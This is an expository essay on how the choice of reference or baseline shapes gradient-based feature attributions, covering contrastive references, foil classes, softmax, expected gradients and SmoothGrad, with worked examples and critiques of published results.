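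An irrelevant reference can distort attributions more. Another model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and Merrick and Taly explained why it gave a well-educated person a low score. When they drew every reference value at random from the feature's whole range, capital gains got an attribution of −0.79 and no other feature exceeded 0.04 in size. Almost all of these random references had capital gains, but the person being explained had none, like more than 90% of the people in the data.

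Averaging over a group can also hide positive and negative contributions that cancel out. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 for a prediction of 210 rentals. But in over 60% of the individual comparisons it had the largest attribution of any feature, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Merrick and Taly therefore recommend checking the spread of the attributions before relying on the average.

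They also grouped the references that lead to similar attributions. For the person with the low predicted income, more than half of the references formed a group that scored equally low, so there was little to explain. Compared with another 28% of the references, which had somewhat higher scores, marital status mattered most, at −0.21. Compared with a small group with scores near 1, capital gains mattered most, at −0.70. All three answers about this prediction are reasonable, but averaging over all references hides the differences between them.

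### Photographs that don't line up

Two photographs usually don't line up pixel by pixel, the way two rows of a table line up column by column or two prompts that differ in a single word line up word by word. The same pixel may show an eye in one photograph and sky in the other, so subtracting one photograph from the other compares an eye with sky.

For example, suppose the score is the total brightness of a five-pixel strip, the input is (0, 1, 1, 0, 0) and the comparison is (0, 0, 1, 1, 0). Both show a white bar two pixels wide, and their scores are equal because the bar's position doesn't affect the total. But gradient times difference gives 0, 1, 0, −1 and 0. These values are arithmetically correct, since one pixel is brighter in the input and another is darker, but they would mislead a reader looking for differences that matter to the model, because only the bar's position has changed.

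In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) compare two photographs without subtracting pixels at the same position. They want to explain why a classifier labels a bird as a crested auklet and not a red-faced cormorant. A typical attribution map might highlight the auklet's crown, neck and beak, although the cormorant shares many of these regions. Their method singles out the beak in both photographs.

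The method works on the output of the network's last convolutional layer, which divides each picture into a grid of 7 by 7 cells with 512 numbers per cell. It replaces one cell of the auklet picture with one cell from the cormorant picture and runs the rest of the network on the result. It tries all 49 × 49 = 2,401 pairs, keeps the swap that raises the probability of "cormorant" the most, and repeats the search until the predicted class changes. This produces a list of matched regions rather than a set of contributions that add up, so the method is an alternative to gradient-based attribution.

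On a data set of 200 bird species, changing the prediction took an average of 7.4 swaps when the other species was chosen at random and 5.3 when it was similar to the original. The network had 79.4% accuracy, and the swapped regions lay on the bird 97% of the time. The method always found the correct cells in a simpler test, where each picture contained one shape in a grid of nine cells and the right answer was known.

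Goyal and colleagues also measured how much the explanation depends on the choice of comparison photograph. When they used different pictures of the same comparison species, the best cell to replace stayed the same in 78% of cases. With different comparison species, agreement fell to 42%. The explanation depended more on the species than on the photograph, as one would hope. These figures cover only the first swap and a coarse grid, so they don't show that pixel-level attributions would be equally stable.

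With free matching, the two swapped regions showed the same body part only 20% of the time. In one example, the method replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. In another, it found the right patch of neck, but the birds' poses didn't match. In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) therefore require the regions to contain the same part and use several comparison images at once. On three data sets of similar-looking categories, this made the explanations 27% more consistent in meaning than those of a competing method.

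Goyal and colleagues tested whether their contrastive explanations help people learn to tell birds apart. The 26 participants, all graduate students in machine learning, practised on pairs of species and saw an explanation after each mistake. Their later accuracy was 78.8%, compared with 74.3% for students who saw ordinary attribution maps and 71.1% for those who were only told that they were wrong. The confidence level was 87% for the advantage over no explanation, below the usual 95%, and only 51% for the advantage over ordinary maps. The experiment is therefore little evidence that contrastive explanations teach better than ordinary maps.

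### Generating a close counterpart

Another solution is to create a comparison image that already lines up with the input. *GANMEX* (Shih, Tien and Karnin, 2020) does this with a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. To explain why a classifier labels a handwritten digit as a 0 and not a 6, the ideal reference keeps the C-shaped stroke that the two digits share, erases the upper right of the 0 and closes the lower loop. Because features with the same value in both images get zero attribution, only the changed pixels can get a nonzero one.

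Shih and colleagues want the reference x̃ to be close to the input x, realistic, and in the other class according to the classifier. They express this as choosing the x̃ that minimises

‖x − x̃‖ − log R(x̃) − log S(x̃)

where R is the probability that the image is realistic and S is the classifier's probability for the other class. In practice they train a generator on a similar objective. Many different sixes would answer the question "what if this had been a 6?", and the distance term selects one near the original.

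Shih and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red, green or blue at random and left the labels unchanged. Without the penalty for moving away from the input, the generator could turn a red digit into a green one, and the comparison would then include a colour difference unrelated to the digit's class.

GANMEX uses the classifier being explained, with its weights fixed, to check that a generated comparison image belongs to the other class. When a separately trained network did this instead, the comparison images looked similar, but randomising the classifier's weights hardly changed the attribution maps. Those maps reflected what the generator had learned about digits, and would have looked much the same for a broken classifier. GANMEX's maps did change when the weights were randomised. However, its comparison images changed too, so this result does not show whether the attribution was better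 or the comparison was just different.

For a numerical test, Shih and colleagues used photographs of objects pasted onto background scenes, and treated each combination of object and scene as a class. When two classes differ only in the object or only in the scene, the attributions should fall on the part that differs. The score is the average absolute attribution in the shared area divided by the average in the area that differs, so lower is better. All the results below use integrated gradients. The random images come from the other class, as in expected gradients, a variant of the method.

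| What differs | Zeros | Nearest training image | Random images of the other class | GANMEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.711 | 0.850 | 0.610 | 0.459 |
| Scene | 2.440 | 1.254 | 1.074 | 1.027 |
| Overall | 1.591 | 0.852 | 0.846 | 0.747 |

The overall value for the nearest training image is probably misprinted. In the other columns, the overall value is close to the average of the two rows above it, which would be about 1.05 here. GANMEX has the lowest value in every row, but its advantage over random images of the other class is small when the scene differs.

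The GANMEX value of 1.027 also illustrates a limit of generated references. If the generator had changed only the scene, the object's pixels would have been identical in both images and their attribution would have been exactly zero. A ratio of about 1 means that the object's pixels received as much attribution as the scene's, so the generator must have altered the object too. The map therefore reflects both the classifier's behaviour and the generator's errors.

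Real comparison images did worse in other ways. On photographs of house numbers, where digits vary in font and colour, both the nearest training image and random images shifted attribution towards the background. For a classifier of apples and oranges, shapes from the nearest training image sometimes appeared in the map. GANMEX highlighted the whole fruit and left the background mostly blank. Shih and colleagues count this as a success because they expect the classifier to use colour, not shape. That is plausible, but they did not establish it independently.

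Shih and colleagues report that the quality of the generated images depends on the number of classes, the number of training images per class, the image size and the difficulty of the task. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, object that earlier generators scatter their changes across the image and entangle them. Their generator can change only a region chosen in advance, such as one containing a single factor of interest. If its output were used as the reference, every pixel outside the region would get an attribution of exactly zero. This would keep changes elsewhere in the image out of the comparison, but a region drawn around a bird's beak could never reveal that the classifier relies on the water behind it.

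### Tumours against healthy tissue

In pathology, the other class can be a natural choice of reference, since doctors already compare diseased tissue with healthy tissue. In *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025) explain the predictions of classifiers that label whole microscope slides. A slide is too large to process at once, so software cuts it into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The classifier then uses these lists to make one prediction for the slide.

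Vu and colleagues used random patches from 30 tumour-free slides as the reference for a slide with a tumour. They rejected zeros because a patch of zeros may not resemble any real patch and may carry an unintended meaning for the network, and they rejected the average of the data because it favours the more common class.

They also changed the quantity to explain. Their method applies integrated gradients to the squared distance between the logits at a point on the path and the logits at the reference, so the attributions add up to

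‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²

This total is never negative, and swapping the two inputs doesn't change it. In the three-feature model, the method multiplies each ordinary contribution by the total difference in score. Against (0.1, 1, 1), feature a gets 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56, and after a swap it gets (−1.6) × (−1.6) = 2.56. A positive attribution therefore means the feature moved the score away from the reference score, either up or down. Against (1, 0, 1), the scores are equal, so all the attributions are zero even though the ordinary contributions include −2 and 2.

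To compare methods, Vu and colleagues started with patches from the opposite class and replaced them with patches from the slide, highest attribution first. They measured how soon the classifier predicted the correct class. These are the results for breast cancer in lymph nodes, where higher is better:

| Method | CLAM, an attention-based classifier | Simpler classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.893 | 0.961 |
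| Integrated gradients | 0.891 | 0.962 |
| Contrastive integrated gradients | 0.950 | 0.965 |

The new method scores highest with both classifiers, though only barely with the simpler one. Its lead is much larger on one type of lung cancer, where it scores 0.603 on CLAM against 0.396 for integrated gradients. On another type, a competing method scores higher with the simpler classifier.

These results support using the squared distance but not the healthy reference, because integrated gradients used the same healthy patches. The plain gradient, which uses no reference, did as well as integrated gradients on the lymph nodes. Comparing healthy patches with zeros under a single attribution method would test the reference better. The evaluation measure also starts from patches of the opposite class, so it relies on the same kind of comparison as the method it evaluates.

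### Should the reference contain a signal?

Sundararajan and colleagues advise using a reference without any signal, so that the features visible in a map are "properties only of the input, and not of the baseline". A contrastive reference conflicts with this advice. A photograph of a cormorant, for example, is full of signal, and traces of it can show up in the auklet's map.

Whether such a trace is a fault depends on what the map is meant to explain. When GANMEX compares a 0 with a 6, the map can highlight empty pixels inside the 0, where the 6 would have had a stroke. The missing stroke is a good reason not to call the digit a 6, but a black reference would always give those pixels zero attribution. Readers need to see the 6 to understand the highlighted gap, so a contrastive map needs to be shown beside its reference. The stray shapes in the apple and orange maps have no such justification,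 because they came from an accidental difference between two photographs.

The question that Shrikumar and colleagues recommend, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?", can lead to either kind of reference, depending on what needs explaining. The cormorant is the better reference for explaining why the network predicts an auklet and not a cormorant, because features that the two birds share receive no attribution. Those shared features do matter for explaining why the network detects a bird at all, so a black image is better for that question because it lets them receive attribution.

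Ankur Taly, one of the developers of integrated gradients, seems to have come to a similar view. He was among those who recommended a signal-free reference in 2017, but two years later he and Merrick argued that people should choose references to fit the question. Shrikumar and colleagues add that computing the contributions against several references may sometimes be best. With photographs, this can also expose accidental differences. If a contribution disappears when one reference picture of a cormorant is replaced with another, it probably reflects something particular to the first picture more than a feature of cormorants.

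## Comparing two classes instead of two inputs

A network gives the same photograph both a gazelle score and a goat score. An attribution method can answer "why gazelle and not goat?" by explaining the difference between these scores, without a second photograph. Goat, the class the network did not predict, is the foil class. The reference input is a separate choice and may still be zero.

Let f = 4a + 2b + c be the gazelle score and g = 4a + c the goat score. At (0.5, 1, 1), f is 5 and g is 3, and gradient times input gives:

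| Score explained | Attribution of a | Attribution of b | Attribution of c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| g | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| f − g | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Only b still has a nonzero attribution. Feature a has the steepest slope in both scores, but it raises them equally, so it doesn't favor either class.

The gradient of f − g is the gradient of f minus the gradient of g, so the last row is the first row minus the second. One backward pass from f − g gives the same result. Swapping the two classes flips every sign and leaves the magnitudes unchanged. With gradient times difference, swapping the two images is not guaranteed to do this.

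Using a comparison image removes features that have the same value in both inputs, whereas using a foil class removes features whose gradient is the same for both class scores.

### Four questions about one photograph

Either kind of contrast can appear with or without the other. With (1, 0.5, 1) as the comparison image, the four combinations are:

| Score | Reference | a | b | c | Sum | Question |
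|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | Zeros | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | What gives this picture its gazelle score? |
| f | Comparison image | −2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Why is its gazelle score lower than the other picture's? |
| f − g | Zeros | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Why does the network favour gazelle over goat here? |
| f − g | Comparison image | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Why does it favour gazelle more strongly here than in the other picture? |

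The third row still depends on what zero means. A pixel with the value zero gets no attribution, even if the two class scores respond to it very differently. A neutral reference now has to give both classes equal scores, rather than a score near zero. If a black image scores 1 for gazelle and 4 for goat, complete attributions of f − g will add up to 3 more than the gazelle's actual lead.

### What softmax ignores

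Suppose we add 3a to both scores, so that f = 7a + 2b + c and g = 7a + c. The attribution of a in the gazelle score rises from 2 to 3.5, now the largest of any feature, but the probability of gazelle is still 0.88. Both logits have risen by 1.5, which multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by e^1.5, and this factor cancels. Shrikumar and colleagues showed algebraically in 2016 that, in general, an input that contributes equally to every class has no effect on any probability.

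Training doesn't determine the size of this shared part, because the usual loss depends only on the probabilities. Suppose a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is correct. The slopes of the loss with respect to the three logits are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the average of the last layer's weights over the classes. That average keeps its random starting value unless a penalty on large weights shrinks it, and it can affect every map made for a single class.

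Explaining the probability removes the shared part, but an input's contribution can then shrink even when its effect on the logit stays the same. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a sigmoid output whose logit is x₁ + x₂, with a reference of zeros, where the output is 0.5. If x₁ is 100 and x₂ is 0, the output is almost 1 and x₁ gets the whole difference of 0.5. If x₂ is also 100, the output is still almost 1, so each input gets 0.25, which is half of what x₁ got before.

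They therefore keep the logits and subtract from each contribution C its average over all n classes:

C′ for class t = C for class t − (1/n) × (sum of C over all classes)

In the two-class example, the averages are 2, 1 and 1, so the gazelle's contributions become 0, 1 and 0, and the goat's become 0, −1 and 0. Their difference is still 0, 2 and 0.

### Erasing an 8 until it becomes a 3

In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues used score differences to test attribution methods on handwritten digits. Their network had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. To turn an 8 into a 3, they computed each pixel's attribution for "8" and subtracted its attribution for "3". They then erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 20% of the image (157 pixels).

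The outcome was the change in the log-odds between the two classes, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. With softmax this equals the difference between the two logits, so the test measures f − g directly. They ran it on 1,000 test images of the original class and compared the methods in box plots:

- DeepLIFT did best with a rule called RevealCancel, which handles positive and negative contributions separately. For the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), gradient times input gives all the credit to one input, and RevealCancel gives each half.
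- DeepLIFT did worse when the Rescale rule replaced RevealCancel on some of the layers.
- Integrated gradients did equally well with 5 and 10 steps, and gradient times input performed about as well as either.
- Guided backpropagation was poor at telling the classes apart, perhaps because it discards negative gradients.

Gradient times input does well here because the test suits it. Erasing a pixel turns it black, which is the method's reference value. Erasing can turn an 8 into a 3, but turning a 3 into an 8 would require new strokes on black pixels, whose attributions are always zero with this reference.

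### One rival class or all of them?

Single-class maps can be nearly useless when two classes rely on the same evidence. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) shows a photograph of a zebra and an elephant in which LRP highlighted both animals and produced the same map for each class. A contrastive version of LRP highlighted only the zebra for the class "zebra". Shared evidence may not fully explain the identical maps, since some LRP rules produce similar maps for any class.

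*Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) gives an example with Grad-CAM, which weights the channels of an inner layer by their average gradients. A network mistook a black-footed albatross for a northern fulmar, with probabilities of 0.22 for albatross and 0.73 for fulmar. Blurring the pixels that counted against "albatross" in the Grad-CAM map for that class lowered the albatross probability to 0.01, when it should have raised it. The same procedure with a contrastive map raised the probability to 0.84.

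A classifier of 200 bird species has 199 possible foils for each prediction. Wang and Wang compare three ways to choose among them:

- **Mean contrast** subtracts the average map of all the other classes. With 200 species, the result was almost identical to the ordinary map, because positive and negative values cancelled in the average.
- **Max contrast** subtracts only the map of the strongest rival. The maps for the top two classes are then exact negatives of each other, and the third class has no influence on either.
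- **Weighted contrast** subtracts every other class's map in proportion to that class's probability, with the weights scaled to add up to 1.

Weighted contrast has a close connection to softmax. If p_t is the probability of the explained class, y_s is the logit of class s, and α_s is the weight of each rival, the slope of the probability is

∂p_t/∂x_i = p_t(1 − p_t) × (∂y_t/∂x_i − Σ α_s × ∂y_s/∂x_i)

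The bracket is the weighted contrast of the gradients. Explaining the probability with gradient times input therefore gives the weighted contrast multiplied by p_t(1 − p_t), the same factor that shrank the fireboat's attributions. The fireboat map already contrasted fireboat with the other classes, but its values were tiny. This proportionality doesn't generally hold for integrated gradients, because the factor and the weights change along the path.

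In their first experiment, Wang and Wang slightly altered 50,000 ImageNet photographs in the direction given by each kind of gradient, for each of nine networks. Weighted contrast raised the target class's probability and the accuracy the most, which was close to guaranteed because it points in the direction in which the probability rises. The more informative result is that larger logits did not reliably bring higher accuracy, so evidence for a class's logit can be poor evidence for the decision.

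Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge repeated the work with their own code in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025). They found an error in the published equation for altering the images, and learned from Wang and Wang that the alterations had been three times as large as reported. They confirmed the pattern after making these corrections.

The second experiment kept only the regions with positive attributions for one class and blurred the rest. It used photographs in which the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1, and measured each class's share of the top two classes' combined probability. The results below are for birds, with attributions from multiplying the values in the last convolutional layer by their gradients:

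| Class explained | Study | Share before blurring | After, single-class map | After, weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | Wang and Wang | 0.710 | 0.753 | 0.820 |
| Most likely | Eriksson and colleagues | 0.712 | 0.695 | 0.789 |
| Second most likely | Wang and Wang | 0.290 | 0.450 | 0.749 |
| Second most likely | Eriksson and colleagues | 0.288 | 0.560 | 0.738 |

In the replication, when the map came from a single class, keeping the supposed evidence for the most likely class even lowered that class's share slightly. Wang and Wang also filled the removed regions with zeros or the average colour instead of a blur, which changed their four results for birds by less than 0.03. The choice of classes mattered far more in this test than the replacement value. However, Eriksson and colleagues could not reproduce the look of the published heatmaps. Their own had much larger negative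 areas, probably because of undocumented choices in how the heatmaps were drawn.

### Why this word and not another?

A language model chooses the next word, or part of a word, from tens of thousands of candidates, so much of the evidence for the chosen word also supports many others. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives an example in which GPT-2 continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary gradient times input usually gives the most credit to the word just before the prediction, in this case "from". That word calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would also fit.

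The contrastive version of gradient-times-input subtracts the foil word's score from the predicted word's score before taking the gradient. The baseline for each input word is still a vector of zeros. The input word that stands out depends on the foil: it is "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

To test the method, they used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence with "herself". Grammar determines which earlier word should decide the matter, here "teenagers". A method scores 1 if it ranks that word first, ½ if it ranks it second, and so on. Yin and Neubig report results for 11 grammatical patterns, which average out as follows:

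| Method | GPT-2 | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Gradient times input, one word | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Gradient times input, word minus foil | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Setting a word vector to zero, one word | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Setting a word vector to zero, word minus foil | 0.65 | 0.73 |

They conclude that contrastive explanations match the grammatical evidence better overall. For gradient times input, this holds only on GPT-2, where the contrastive version did better on 7 of the 11 patterns. On GPT-Neo it did better on 3, and on average it was no better than random numbers. Actually setting the word vectors to zero worked much better on that model, so the problem was probably that the gradient estimated this effect poorly, not the choice of foil.

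Contrast did worse on some patterns, such as "Phillip was lifting this mouse", where the deciding word "this" comes directly before the prediction. With GPT-2, ordinary gradient times input scored 0.98 on this pattern and the contrastive version scored 0.51. The ordinary version may have scored so well only because it favours the preceding word anyway. Contrast tended to help more when the deciding word was further away.

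Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, and collected 4,000 answers. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with the contrastive version. When the model had chosen the wrong word, their accuracy was close to chance, at 49.8% with gradient times input and 52.3% with the contrastive version. The benefit of contrast was statistically significant but small.

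For text classifiers, the foil may matter even less. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) argues that explaining why a biography suggests a dentist rather than an accountant takes different evidence than explaining why it suggests a dentist rather than a surgeon. But *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) found high agreement between explanations with and without a foil. The study tested three kinds of model, each in three sizes, on four data sets, with gradient times input among the methods. Both kinds of explanation matched the words that people had marked in 100 biographies equally well. One possible reason for the difference from next-word prediction is that a classifier has few classes, so evidence for one often counts against the rest.

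More recent work uses foils to find out why language models make mistakes. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the first wrong token (a word or part of a word) in a model's answer. It explains that token's logit minus the logit of a token that would have led to a correct answer, using AttnLRP, a form of gradient times input with modified slopes inside the network. In one case, the prompt asked for a travel plan without commas, and the small model Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma where "and" would have been acceptable. The word "commas" in the prompt should have counted against the comma, but it did so only in the larger Qwen3-4B.

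Tan and colleagues took 60 such mistakes and masked the highest-ranked input tokens in each until the model no longer preferred the wrong output token. They had to mask 1.7 tokens on average with AttnLRP and 3.7 with plain gradients, which failed in 3.3% of cases. The method needs a suitable foil, and they obtained a usable pair of tokens for only 17% to 41% of the mistakes, depending on the benchmark. Many errors in mathematics also remained unexplained. The exact choice of foil seemed to matter less. In 12 cases where they tried three other foils, an average of 7.5 of the ten most important tokens stayed the same.

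Even for a single output word, attributing its probability instead of its logit brings in a comparison with other words. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) applied integrated gradients with a zero baseline to a language model's answers to 120 questions. The rank correlation of the prompt tokens' attributions was 0.57 between the logit and the log-probability, 0.62 between the logit and the probability, and 0.47 between the log-probability and the probability.

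The last figure is surprising because the gradients of the log-probability and the probability at any one point differ only by a factor of p, so gradient times input would rank the tokens identically for both. Integrated gradients can rank them differently because p changes along the path from the zero vectors to the prompt. Numerical error may also contribute. In a separate test on the same model, the attributions still missed the change in the logit by a median of 47% after 200 steps.

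## References meant to carry no information

Many users have no particular comparison image in mind and want to know why a photograph got its score. The natural reference for that question is an image with nothing in it, and zero is still the usual choice. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for explanation methods, uses a zero baseline by default because people typically consider it neutral.

An input that looks empty to a person may still carry information for a network. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes how replacing features with a fixed value, such as zero or the average colour, can cause a model to misclassify inputs that still contain the relevant features. In one example, a model predicts "healthy" after part of the input is replaced.

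### Five ways to fill an empty image

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares several substitutes for a black image. A strip of seven pixels, (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0), is enough to show how they differ. Black is 0 and white is 1, so the strip shows a white bar. If the score is the total brightness, every slope is 1 and each attribution is the pixel's difference from the reference. The two noise rows each use one random draw:

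| Reference | Attributions of the seven pixels | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 3 |
| Most distant image | −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1 | −1 |
| Blurred copy | 0, −⅓, ⅓, 0, ⅓, −⅓, 0 | 0 |
| Uniform noise | −0.6, −0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.5, −0.8, −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Gaussian noise around the input | −0.1, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0, −0.1 | 0.2 |

A constant colour assumes that absence looks the same in every part of every picture, and it hides pixels of that colour.

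The most distant image avoids this by setting each pixel to the end of the valid range further from its input value, so every pixel differs from the reference by at least half the range. But this reference is a rough negative of the input and still clearly shows the bar, so it doesn't represent missing information. It also favours extreme values. A black or white pixel differs from its reference by 1 and a mid-grey pixel by only 0.5, so at equal slopes the grey pixel gets half as much attribution.

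With a blurred copy as the reference, absence means a loss of detail, which is close to how people experience an unclear picture. Blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours, so edges and fine textures get large attributions and smooth areas get small ones. The table's blur averages each pixel with its two neighbours, and the middle of the bar gets an attribution of zero. The attributions sum to 0 because blurring this strip leaves its total brightness unchanged, so the reference still has everything the score measures. Similarly, *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (Choi, Duplessis and Belongie, 2024) points out that a real network trained on blurred pictures may be as confident about a blurred reference as about the original, or more so.

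A uniform noise reference represents absence by setting each pixel to a random value from the valid range. Some input pixels happen to be close to their reference value and so get small attributions. The third pixel of the strip gets 0.1 and the fourth gets 0.7, although both are white and have the same slope. When Choi and colleagues explained noisy photographs against a noise reference, neighbouring pixels of the same object also got very different attributions.

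A Gaussian reference adds a random number, usually a small one, to each pixel of the input. At low noise levels the object remains visible in the reference, so very little information is missing. At high levels, if the values must stay in the valid range, the reference approaches uniform noise.

For other kinds of data, noise can be designed to resemble real inputs. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of depression detection from brain signals, uses zeros as one reference, to represent a complete absence of signal, and Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the training recordings as another. The noise preserves a recording's general statistics but disrupts its patterns over time, so features that depend on those patterns should stand out.

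### Averaging over many references

A single random reference can leave accidental marks on an attribution map. To reduce these, one can draw many references and average the results. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, call this expected gradients and draw the references from the training data. Missing information then means not knowing which training example one is looking at. Unlike references made of independent noise, these preserve the relations between neighbouring pixels.

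Writing IG for integrated gradients, D for the distribution of references and E for an average, the definition is

EG_i(x) = E[IG_i(x, x′)], with x′ drawn from D

or, with the integral written out as an average over points on the line,

EG_i(x) = E[(x_i − x′_i) × ∂f/∂x_i(x′ + α(x − x′))], with x′ drawn from D and α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1

The second form is easy to compute. We draw a training example, pick a random point on the line between it and the input, and multiply the gradient at that point by the difference between the input and the example. We then average over many draws.

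The attributions for a single reference sum to f(x) − f(x′). Since f(x) is the same in every comparison, averaging gives

Σ EG_i(x) = f(x) − E[f(x′)]

Erion and colleagues write that the attributions sum to the output, but this is true only if the average score of the references is zero.

For a linear model with slopes w_i, each comparison contributes w_i(x_i − x′_i), and the average is

EG_i(x) = w_i × (x_i − E[x′_i])

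Averaging gradient times difference over many references gives the same result as using the average input as the only reference, so the averaging is unnecessary. In the model f = 4a + 2b + c at (0.5, 1, 1), the attributions are 2, 2 and 1 against (0, 0, 0), and −2, 0 and 0 against (1, 1, 1). They average to 0, 1 and 0.5, which are also the attributions against (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). These sum to 1.5, which is the score of 5 minus the average reference score of 3.5.

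If the function is nonlinear, averaging attributions over several references can give a different result from using the average input as the reference. For example, suppose the risk at blood sugar level g is |g − 100| / 10, and we explain a healthy level of 100 against two patients with levels of 60 and 140. Each patient has a risk of 4, so expected gradients gives −4, meaning that the healthy level lowers the risk by 4 compared with these patients. Their average level is 100, which is healthy, so using it as the reference gives an attribution of 0. Sarpong and Commey also warn that an average input can be highly atypical, even if it lies near the data.

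Averaging over references takes more computation. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows that, for the same number of samples, the attributions of expected gradients add up to a value further from the correct total than those of integrated gradients, because the samples have to cover the references as well as the path. Erion and colleagues developed expected gradients to penalise undesirable attributions during training, where one reference per example can be enough because the errors average out over many steps. More references improve the attributions, but Hesse and colleagues found that training with 32 references took about 130 times as long as training with gradient times input on a bias-free network.

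On synthetic data with correlated features, Erion and colleagues found that expected gradients scored higher than integrated gradients on 17 of 18 measures. The advantage was small, for example 3.731 against 3.667. They report a p-value of 0.00007, which treats the measures as 18 independent trials. All 18 used the same kind of data and many are near variants of one another, so the p-value overstates the evidence.

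### What averaging gains and what it hides

The best argument for averaging is that it doesn't deny pixels credit just because they match a single baseline colour. If the network uses the black parts of a killer whale, those pixels can get credit because they differ from the pixels in the same positions in most training photographs.

This doesn't remove blind spots altogether. Under the linear formula, a pixel at its average value gets an attribution of zero however steep its slope, as feature a did in the three-feature example. Nonlinear networks can give such a pixel some attribution, but they aren't guaranteed to.

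That zero for feature a also hides two large contributions, +2 and −2, so Merrick and Taly's advice to check the spread of the attributions applies here too.

The average score can also be a strange point of comparison. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that there may be no possible input with that score. If half the references score 0 and half score 1, the attributions explain why the input's score differs from 0.5, a score none of the references has.

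Most importantly, somebody still has to choose the population. An example from Merrick and Taly shows how much depends on it. A moving company's model recommends hiring only applicants who are male and good at lifting, so the score is the product of two yes-or-no features. Among the applicants, 10% are women who are not good lifters, 40% are men who are not, and 50% are men who are. For a man who lifts well, the attributions are:

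| References | Being male | Lifting well | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual applicants | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| All four combinations equally often | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

Merrick and Taly computed these attributions as Shapley values, but expected gradients gives the same numbers for a product of two features. The model treats the two features identically. Being male gets almost no credit in the first row because 90% of the applicants are men, so an auditor could easily miss that the model rejects every woman. The second row reveals this, but a quarter of its references are women who lift well, and no applicant is such a woman. Uniformly chosen references are suitable for explaining the model's rule, but the actual applicants are better references for explaining what distinguishes this man from the people he is competing with.

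Even when the reference is a real example, the straight line from it to the input can pass through points unlike the data. A point halfway between two photographs looks like a double exposure, which the network has probably never seen in training. Sarpong and Commey raise this concern about the path from zero, where training does little to determine the slopes.

### SmoothGrad times input still compares with zero

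*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* links expected gradients to SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image. The published derivation drops a minus sign, and the two methods are less alike than it suggests.

Let the reference be x′ = x + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Then x − x′ is −ε, and a point on the line from x′ to x is x + (1 − α)ε. Expected gradients becomes

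EG_i = E[−ε_i × ∂f/∂x_i(x + (1 − α)ε)]

The version of SmoothGrad that multiplies each noisy copy by its own gradient is

SG_i = E[(x_i + ε_i) × ∂f/∂x_i(x + ε)]

The article has +ε_i in the first formula, which makes SmoothGrad look like expected gradients with an extra term for the image. With the correct sign, the noise has opposite signs in the two products. SmoothGrad also always takes slopes at the noisy copy, while expected gradients takes them at points between that copy and the image.

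For f = x², the slope is 2x and the averages can be worked out exactly:

EG = −σ² and SG = 2x² + 2σ²

At x = 3 with σ = 1, expected gradients correctly gives −1, the score of 9 minus the noisy references' average score of 10. SmoothGrad times input gives 20, close to the 18 of ordinary gradient times input. For a linear model, SmoothGrad times input equals gradient times input, w_i x_i, and expected gradients is 0 because the average reference is the image itself.

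SmoothGrad times input therefore keeps the zero reference and only smooths the slopes. Expected gradients with Gaussian noise explains why the clean image scores differently from noisy versions of it, which is a much narrower question. Deng and colleagues call a Gaussian around the input a common choice for averaged attributions, so users should check that this is the comparison they want. (Cutting the noise off at black and white changes the numbers, since a black pixel can then only become brighter.)

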